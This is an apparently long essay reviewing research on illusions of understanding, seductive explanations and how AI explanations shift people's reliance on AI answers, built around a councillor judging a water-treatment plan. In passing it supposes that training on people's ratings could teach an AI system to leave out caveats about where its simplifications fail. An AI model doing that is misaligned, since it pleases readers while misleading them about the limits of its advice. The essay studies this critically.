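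An AI system may not need to understand water chemistry to help people understand it. Malfatti imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that human activity is warming the planet but thinks she has a duty to teach the scientific consensus. Lilith studies the right reports and explains them accurately. Malfatti argues that Lilith's students can come to understand climate change from her even though she doesn't understand it herself, as long as she understands the theory. If that's correct, people could also learn from a machine that believes nothing, provided it presents the theory accurately and applies it correctly when they ask about new cases. A machine that could only reproduce the standard account couldn't help the councillor when she asked about solder.

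The dispute over whether understanding can be transmitted is partly about words. *Transmitting Understanding* (Walters, 2025) divides transmission into three stages and argues that the conflicting intuitions come from different stages. It concludes that understanding can be transmitted. Nobody in the debate denies that explanations often help people understand, or that hearers usually have to do some work of their own. The practical difficulty is that a hearer who hasn't done this work may have the same feeling of understanding as one who has.

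### Why the feeling is a poor guide

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding, the "a-ha" that comes when something makes sense. Biases and other psychological influences can easily produce it. Scientists can better recognize a good explanation by checking whether the model behind it makes good predictions.

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, agrees that the feeling is unreliable, but thinks Trout's advice suits people with unlimited time. Nobody can test every explanation they hear, so people need a signal that they have thought about something enough for now. Nguyen suggests that they use confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal that they can stop. He presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. If it's true, anyone who can artificially produce the feeling of clarity can get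 people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws in an explanation.

Part of the feeling of understanding is ease. Studies have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it's familiar or set in a more legible font. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach calculated that ease is a useful guide to truth where people meet more true statements than false ones. But this holds only as long as true statements are easier to process than false ones, and a language model can phrase both equally smoothly.

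Nguyen is mostly concerned with manipulators, such as the inventors of conspiracy theories, who have an advantage over honest explainers because they don't have to get anything right. He adds that an environment can be hostile without anyone intending it, as an excellent pastry shop is to his attempts to eat healthily. AI explanations could also become too clear unintentionally, if training on people's ratings rewards clarity even about subjects that are not clear.

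The feeling of understanding can be useful. In *The Eureka Heuristic*, Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue that flashes of insight help people pick the right solution to a problem. But people who have an insight have usually been working on the problem, so the feeling draws on what they know about it. When the councillor reads a finished explanation, her feeling may reflect little more than how well it is written.

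The best-known evidence that people overrate their understanding is a series of experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
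3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Using several variations of this method, Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers have found it in children and experts.

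Some of the drop may be a statistical artefact. A person who happens to rate herself too high on one occasion will tend to give a more ordinary rating the next time, whatever she does in between. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) raises the same problem about the Dunning-Kruger effect, the related finding that most non-experts overestimate their abilities. Researchers still disagree about how much of that effect is an artefact. The drop in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments probably isn't only an artefact, because that wouldn't obviously explain why ratings fell more for mechanisms than for capitals and recipes.

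One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something, or what it is for, with knowing how it works inside. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker and asks, "How does this work?" He wants instructions, and would be annoyed to hear about short-range radio waves. Because people use the same words to ask both questions, someone who can operate a device may believe she knows how it works inside. Similarly, the councillor knows what chloramine is for, and could mistake that for knowing what it does to a pipe.

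*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that people may also count information they can look up as their own knowledge. It predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as AI makes information easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they think highly of its source.

Trying to explain how something works can also reduce the illusion of understanding it. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes research by Philip Fernbach and colleagues on political policies. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing a policy had neither effect. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing can also expose the illusion of understanding unrelated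 things.

The councillor's two pages mostly list reasons in favour of the plan, so rereading them is likely to leave her as confident as before. She would do better to put them away and write down, step by step, how a change of disinfectant could move lead from a pipe into a glass of water. She would get stuck almost immediately, and she would notice this without a chemist's help. If she did manage to write out the steps, she would learn less about her understanding than if she got stuck. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to explain zippers from what they already knew, but someone who has just read an explanation can repeat it without understanding it, which is another reason to try a case the explanation doesn't mention.

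### Explanations that feel better without being better

Psychologists have also changed explanations in ways that add nothing useful and measured whether people liked them more. In the best-known experiments, published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact that you know. The good explanations gave a mechanism, in this case that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad ones restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some explanations of each kind also said that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which does not explain it.

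The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad. But the irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, and good explanations less satisfying to the experts. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a related series in which people compared a good and a bad explanation directly. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Any reference to the brain was enough to sway them, even without technical jargon.

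Later work supports a modest version of this result. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect on laypeople. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that two reviews and several other studies failed to reproduce the persuasive effect that psychologists once also attributed to pictures of brains.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a more complicated result. From 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

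| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The neuroscience hardly improved the bad explanation but made the good one much less satisfying, so the gap between them shrank from 0.87 points to 0.21. This study used a single item in a lecture hall, and the ratings varied a lot from year to year. Väth and colleagues ran a second study online with all 18 of the original findings. They got usable ratings from 430 people, far fewer than the 1,000 they had planned for. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in the original experiments. Good explanations still scored higher than bad ones, but by a surprisingly small margin.

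That small margin should worry anyone who relies on readers to spot a bad explanation. The bad explanations were circular, and a careful reader can notice that without knowing any psychology. A water plan could contain the same fault, as in "Chloramine stays in the pipes longer because it is a more persistent disinfectant," which sounds like a reason but only repeats the claim.

Empty reasons can affect what people do as well as how they feel. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. People agreed more readily to a small request if it ended with "because I have to make copies", though everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. For a large request the empty reason made no difference, which suggests that people pay more attention when more is at stake. Similarly, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and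 colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which apparent support for a chatbot's answer raised people's trust even when the content of that support was random.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people also prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or add an empty label for the thing being explained. Follow-up experiments separated length from neuroscience and showed that length doesn't account for the effect of neuroscience. A preference for detail makes some sense when the explainer is human, but a language model can easily add another page.

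Reasoning traces are long, detailed and written in the style of someone thinking, so they could be expected to produce a strong feeling of understanding. Lack and colleagues argue that they do something worse, which is to encourage people to defer to the system. On their account, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage people to see the system as a mind. People defer to it only when they also think it knows more than they do, and the reputation of machines for precision and objectivity encourages them to think so.

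Lack and colleagues make an argument and review earlier studies, but report no experiment of their own. In one striking study they cite, clinicians saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts, and some of them said "the model must know something I don't". They also mention that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against the source. This is weaker evidence, because many of those people may have wanted to know something trivial. Lack and colleagues say that traces don't necessarily increase deference, and much of their evidence concerns other kinds of explanation.

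They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons. The evidence supports telling users that a trace doesn't prove the system has understood anything, but it doesn't support discouraging them from asking. A councillor who had followed that advice and asked only for the recommendation would never have seen the note about lead pipes.

### Simplified explanations

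An explanation for a novice has to leave things out, and often it has to say things that aren't strictly true. This isn't a fault in itself, because experts do the same. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete. It uses the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an essential part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the effect. The cause alone isn't enough, and other sets of conditions could produce the same effect. In this sense, the switch to chloramine caused the lead in Washington's water. The lead pipes were also needed, and other things can put lead in water. Nobody could list every condition, so any usable explanation picks out a few.

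Catherine Elgin goes further and defends using falsehoods in science, such as idealized models, when they help people understand. Nguyen adds that scientists still choose these models to understand the world correctly, whereas a manipulator chooses whatever feels clearest.

Suppose the AI system tells the councillor that chlorine escapes from water like the fizz from an open drink, and that chloramine goes flat more slowly. This is false, because chlorine in a closed pipe disappears mainly by reacting with substances in the water and on the pipe walls. It's still a good simplification for someone who wants to know which streets are at risk. It correctly implies that water loses more of its disinfectant the longer it travels, and that the switch will help most at the far end.

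The same comparison badly misleads someone who wants to know whether the switch is safe. Fizz doesn't react with the bottle, so the comparison gives her no reason to think the pipes could matter. But a disinfectant that reacts with the pipe walls can affect what comes off them, which is how switching chemicals can release lead. A simplification gives a reader partial understanding when it leads to roughly the right answers to the questions she will use it for, but it misleads her when the part left out would have changed her decision.

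A novice can't tell from the explanation which of these she has been given, because she doesn't know what is missing. The explainer has to tell her where the simplification stops working. One sentence is enough, such as "This comparison is fine for working out where the disinfectant runs low, but it ignores reactions with the pipes, which matter if yours contain lead." That sentence would make the explanation a little less clear, so training a system to please its readers may teach it to leave the sentence out.

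### What partial understanding is good for

In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's understanding of how the world works as remarkably coarse and full of gaps. He adds that professional scientists may not be so different, and that science works anyway. People often manage with partial understanding. A driver who knows only that brakes work by friction can see why they might overheat on a long descent, even if she can't repair them.

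The councillor's partial understanding helps her ask better questions. Before she read the pages, she could only have asked whether the plan was safe, and the system would have answered yes. Now she can ask who counted the lead pipes, in what year, and whether the count included pipes on private land. Even if she can't judge a technical answer, she can check whether it gives the year of the count.

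It can also help her notice what the explanation left out. Malfatti describes a history teacher who tells her class that France might still have a king if Louis XVI had been more flexible. Her students learn what the revolution depended on by thinking about how it could have gone differently. The councillor can likewise ask the system to describe a town where the switch would be a mistake. If it describes a town with old pipes, soft water and no money for testing, and hers has all three, she has learned something that two pages about the benefits left out. The system could invent such a town as easily as it could invent a benefit, so she should treat its description as a list of things to look into.

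Finally, she can work out what should happen next. The philosopher Stephen Grimm describes grasping a system as being able to anticipate how a change in one part would affect the others. The councillor can do this in a small way. If chloramine does last longer in the pipes, tap water at the far end of town should contain more disinfectant a few weeks after the switch than it did before, which the public laboratory can measure. If the level hasn't gone up, she will know that something in the explanation was wrong, though she'll need a chemist to tell her what.

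## How explanations change reliance on AI

The council votes on Thursday, but the public laboratory can test the tap water only after the switch. The two pages help the councillor only if they make her better at approving sound plans and rejecting dangerous ones. She can't tell from a single plan whether they do. Researchers can test this on groups of readers by showing them AI answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

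### Trust, agreement and reliance

A person relies on an AI system when she acts on its answer. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs". In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that either can occur without the other. People may distrust a system but have no choice about using it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

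Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting answers that are right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. These terms describe outcomes, so a person can overrely on an answer without being unreasonable. Suppose a novice accepts every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time. Her overreliance is as high as it can be, because she accepts every wrong answer, but she is also right 99% of the time and probably couldn't do better.

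Suppose the two pages raise the councillor's trust in the system from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. That is a good result if the system's plans are nearly always sound and a bad one if half of them are dangerous, but the trust score would be the same either way.

Explanations can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with an AI system more often, without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People accept 75% of its answers without explanations and 95% with them, and in both cases they are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Their own scores still rise from 65 to 77, because they agree more often with a system that is usually right. If the system had been right on only half of the questions, the same explanations would have left their scores at 50.

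### How the experiments work

The standard experiment avoids this by scoring right and wrong answers separately:

1. Researchers collect questions whose answers they know, along with an AI system's answers, some of them wrong.
2. They assign people at random to see either the AI's answer alone or the answer with an explanation.
3. Each person accepts or rejects each answer.
4. The researchers work out how often each group accepted the right answers and how often it accepted the wrong ones.

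A useful explanation widens the gap between the rate at which people accept correct answers and the rate at which they accept wrong ones. An explanation that raises both rates equally only makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a reader's acceptance, which measures how strongly that acceptance indicates that the answer is right.

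Many experiments also have people answer the question themselves before they see what the AI says. Raees and Papangelis found this step in 20 of their 22 experiments. Without it, researchers can't distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who would have given the same answer anyway. With it, they can calculate two further measures:

relative AI reliance = times a person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / times she was wrong at first and the AI was right

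relative self-reliance = times a person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one / times she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell when the AI is right scores 1 on both. Neither measure counts cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, even if both are wrong.

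### What the pooled studies found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their paper. Results differed a lot between studies.

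Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that explanations help, because the pooled figure doesn't separate trust in right answers from trust in wrong ones. Atf and Lewis make a similar point when they advise designers to focus more on making systems trustworthy and less on making people trust them. They also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to the residents, who trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it rather than a company that wanted to profit from it. Goldman recommends that novices use this kind of evidence about interests.

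A second meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 33 studies of how well people chose between two options. It measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores vary. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who saw the answer without an explanation.

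If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 70% of it. A gain of 0.09 would move them ahead of about 54%. Nearly all the benefit of an AI answer with an explanation therefore seems to come from the answer.

Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poor randomization or dropping participants after the experiment started. The estimated gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. When he left out only the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer quite significant.

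The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The gain was 0.11 for lists of influential factors, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for statements of what would have changed the result, but these estimates were too uncertain to rank. Haag did not cover written rationales like the councillor's two pages. He measured overall accuracy, which can rise just because people agree more often with a system that is more accurate than they are, so a gain of 0.09 doesn't establish that explanations helped anyone to spot a wrong answer.

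In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. Their paper appeared before ChatGPT, but the same pattern has also been found with language models. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations of answers to general-knowledge questions increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

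### Judging answers without being able to check them

People can often check an answer to a general-knowledge question, or at least have a hunch about it. Palod and colleagues designed their exam-problem study to find out what explanations do for people who can't. They recruited people who had finished high school and used problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics and science to read an explanation, but the researchers expected few of them to be able to solve the problems. They therefore resemble the councillor more closely than the participants in most such experiments do.

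Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- One group saw only the answer of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.
- The second also saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model argued for the answer.
- The third saw a summary of R1's reasoning trace.
- The fourth saw the full trace.
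- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, and the resulting likelihood ratio. The last column shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust".

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | False trust |
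|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 40.9% |

All the ratios are low. If an AI system is right 80% of the time, a ratio of 1.44 means a reader's acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to about 85%. When the reader sees only the answer, acceptance raises that probability to about 82%.

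Palod and colleagues conclude that traces, summaries and one-sided explanations increase false trust, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support the first conclusion, because false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these people knew too little to judge an answer on its own. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little. If so, the lower false trust in those groups suggests that explanations helped.

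The second conclusion has a similar problem. The paper says that only readers of the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. But readers of the summary did too. They accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw the answer alone. Readers of the full trace accepted far more right answers than that group and almost exactly as many wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was about 60%, the same as for readers of the two-sided explanation.

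The one-sided explanation comes closest to what the paper warns about, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points. But a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a margin of error of about ±14 points. The true margin is probably wider, since each person made eight judgements, which are not independent. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size.

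The significance tests in the appendix compare the other groups only with the two-sided group. No test compares a trace, a summary or a one-sided explanation with the answer alone, so the claim that these increase false trust is untested. Of the 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, two were significant. Readers of the two-sided explanation judged more accurately than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% with the answer alone to 46.9% with the two-sided explanation, but this drop was not significant even without a correction (p = 0.156).

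The results also depended on whether participants thought they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, 58.9% of their judgements were correct with the full trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation. With the one-sided explanation, which is the most like the councillor's two pages, 51.2% were correct, about as good as guessing. Among participants who thought they could solve the problem given more time, the two-sided explanation did best. Among those who said they already knew the solution, it did worst, at 61.5%, compared with 80% for the answer alone. Some of them may have rejected a right answer after reading the arguments against it, but this comparison probably rests on few judgements, because the problems were meant to be too hard for the participants.

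### What the two-sided explanation may do

In one of the study's problems, R1 correctly evaluates an integral. The case against its answer lists mistakes that somebody might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result or getting a sign wrong, but doesn't identify any that R1 did make. A careful reader could notice this without being able to do the integral. If cases against wrong answers tend to name a particular faulty step, even novices could get some evidence from this difference about whether an answer is right. Nobody has tested whether this is how two-sided explanations work. The two-sided text could also be twice as long as the one-sided text, and length alone can affect readers.

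Participants were more accurate when they found the two-sided explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%). The pattern reversed with the full trace. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues take this to mean that the more convincing a trace is, the worse people become at catching errors. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so having accepted an answer may have inclined them to call the trace helpful.

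The percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with "unhelpful" ones. Feeling helped was therefore only a very weak sign that an answer was correct.

### What changes if the AI is usually right

The researchers deliberately made half of the answers wrong so that they would have enough errors to measure how people respond to them. A nearly perfect system would have produced almost none. But few people would keep using a system that was wrong half the time, and current models get far more of these exam problems right.

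The AI's accuracy affects which explanation looks best. Suppose the AI was right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Readers of the full trace would then judge 69% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for readers of the one-sided explanation, 65% for readers of the two-sided explanation and 57% for people who saw only the answer. Someone who accepted every answer without reading any explanation would do better than all of these groups, at 80%. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a more accurate AI, so these figures are only illustrative.

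They also give equal weight to both kinds of mistake, which the councillor shouldn't do. Turning down a sound plan means keeping chlorine for another year, while approving a dangerous one could put lead in the drinking water. Out of 100 plans from the same system, the two-sided explanation would prevent between one and two bad approvals compared with the full trace, but cause about six more needless rejections. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a bad approval does more than about four times as much harm as a needless rejection. This is surely true for drinking water but not for a film recommendation, where the reader might as well skip the arguments against.

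Asking an AI system to argue both sides is a sensible habit for a novice with a lot to lose, and it takes almost no effort. But the evidence that it works better than other explanations comes from only one small experiment, which used answers from a model that newer models have since surpassed.

### Abandoning a right answer

Larger experiments have studied people who have some view of their own. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Over three quarters of the participants had no background in machine learning. They first decided alone, using details such as the applicant's income and credit history. Then they saw a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

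A control group saw only the prediction. A second group could also explore a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the most influential factors and the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction. The other three groups got the same explanations through chatbots. One chatbot offered a fixed menu of questions. Another used the same menu but kept bringing up the factors the user had relied on in her first decision. The third ran on GPT-4, and users could ask it anything.

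| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 74% | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 89% | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Menu chatbot with the user's own factors | 85% | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

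The fourth and fifth columns are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Explanations made people agree with the AI significantly more often in all four groups. The differences in accuracy were small and not quite significant (p = 0.059). Every group would have done better by always accepting the AI's prediction.

The biggest change came when a person was right and the AI was wrong. People who saw only the AI's prediction kept their right answer 57% of the time, compared with 11% for people who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot. Each person can have had only about three such cases, so individual scores are rough, but the difference between the groups is much too large to be due to chance. The GPT-4 group also spent nearly three times as long on the study as the control group. The factors they named as important to their decisions matched the AI's ranking less closely than those named by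 the other groups that received explanations.

Conversing with the system about a wrong prediction made people more likely to adopt it. He and colleagues suspect that exploring so many explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which led them to overestimate the system. The same could easily happen to the councillor if she spent an evening asking the system about its plan.

An experiment with car prices gives a reason not to blame explanations for too much. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI system gave them advice, and about half of them also saw which features of the car had most influenced that advice. The system was originally right 98% of the time, so the researchers tampered with its inputs until half of its advice was wrong. On average, the advice led each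 person to correct 0.6 wrong answers and give up 1.0 right ones.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations lead people to follow an AI system's wrong advice. In their account, explanations make the system seem transparent, so people think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the result. Their data only partly support this. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, and seeing them had almost no correlation with following right advice (0.04) and little with following wrong advice (0.11). In a sample of 200, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

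The stronger relationships involve how people rated the system in a survey at the end. Those who found it more transparent had followed more of its advice, both right and wrong. But following the advice may have led to the higher ratings, since people who have just changed several answers to match an AI system have a motive for describing it as clear and competent. Seeing the AI as responsible for the outcome had the strongest relationship with following wrong advice (0.32), and it too may be a result of following the advice. It's still a plausible danger for a council, because a member who thinks of the plan as the system's decision has less reason to telephone the plumber.

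### Making people think first

The best-known remedy for overreliance is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. The most obvious example is requiring them to answer the question themselves first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the methods that improved reliance in their 22 experiments. They list showing the AI's uncertainty, similar examples or influential factors as having no effect.

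However, reducing overreliance can also lead people to reject more correct answers. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, who tested several ways of improving people's reliance on language models. Their methods reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when a method makes people more suspicious of all answers, including the correct ones.

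Novices are especially likely to lose accuracy this way. Suppose a novice would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and an AI system gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she answers first and then sticks to her answer whenever they disagree, she avoids 12 of the system's 20 errors but also rejects 32 of its right answers. Compared with always following the system, her overreliance falls from 100% to 40%, which would look like a success in many studies, but her score falls from 80 to 60. As in the argument over preemption, overriding the system helps only if she can recognize when she knows better.

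Answering first does not stop people from deferring to the AI either. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone answered first, and those who then saw explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The researchers modelled one chatbot on cognitive forcing by having it compare the user's own reasons with the AI's. Its users kept 26% of their right answers, hardly more than the 23% kept by users of the ordinary menu chatbot. Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see an AI's explanation. But their experiment counted changes from an initial judgement, so participants had apparently made one and still followed a good deal of wrong advice.

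Thinking first also takes effort, and people decide whether the effort is worthwhile. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people overrelied less when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. They might check an AI-written email before sending it to their boss, but not an AI's label for the mood of a tweet. A method that works on paid volunteers for twenty minutes may therefore not work on an official who has forty plans to approve and faces no consequences for approving a bad one.

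Telling people where the system fails suits novices better than having them solve the problem themselves, because it asks less of them. A novice can easily tell whether a warning about towns with old pipes applies to her town. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, Chiang and Yin found that a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced overreliance. Confidence scores are less helpful. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

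Before the councillor reads the system's disinfection plan, she could write down what she knows about the town's pipes, including which streets are oldest and who last replaced anything there. When she then reads that few lead pipes remain, she can compare that claim with her notes. She would gain little from working out her own plan first, since she has no good way to decide between the two plans.

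## Explanations that can be checked in part

The councillor can check the claim about lead pipes against her notes, which verifies a small part of the plan, but she can't verify the chemistry, however clearly the two pages describe it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, even a clear, detailed and faithful explanation won't improve her decision if it doesn't help her verify the answer.

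### Mazes and certificates

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system's answer is yes. If she gets only that answer, she can either trust it or solve the maze herself, in which case the system has saved her no work. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. She can do this without knowing how the system works or how often it's right.

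Many problems in computer science are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. For example, it can take an extremely long time to find out whether three colours are enough to colour the dots in a large network so that no two connected dots match. But checking a finished colouring only takes one look at each connection. Computer scientists call a finished colouring, or a path drawn through a maze, a certificate. A certificate is supplied with an answer and makes the answer much easier to check than to find.

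Certificates can make even a bad adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories. She gets 80% right on her own, and the AI advising her is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, so she gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

A drawn path can only confirm a "yes", though. If the path goes through a wall, there may still be another path that doesn't. In a harder version of the task, the reader must decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld suggest drawing the shortest path to each exit, but the reader would still have to trust that no shorter path to that exit exists.

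The councillor's main worry, that the switch will put lead in the water, resembles the harder cases. One bad water sample from anywhere in town could refute the claim that it won't, but no single observation could confirm it. She can expect a certificate only for parts of the plan, such as a list of the addresses that have lead pipes.

### How well the thesis has held up

Fok and Weld collected results from 29 experimental settings in published studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone, which is called complementary performance. In 21 settings they didn't. In three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The remaining five were clear successes, and they were the only settings in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer.

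The same form of explanation could succeed on one task and fail on another. Written rationales succeeded for answering quiz questions but failed for predicting stock prices. Highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can show where Einstein was born, but highlighting words in a film review can't establish whether the review is positive, because the rest of the review may contradict them.

The perfect split is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public. One of the five successes, an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, is also now in doubt. In it, people who could question a chatbot did better than both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse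 when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would produce complementary performance without any verification.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether people do better when an AI tells them what to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by importance. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one point on the list was likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

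People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group had beaten the AI, and both had become more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

This is consistent with the thesis, since Fok and Weld say an explanation has to make checking easy enough, but it shows how much that condition rules out. Tracing a path takes seconds and no training, while looking up a point of contract law can leave a novice with another text she can't assess.

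### Sources and contradictions

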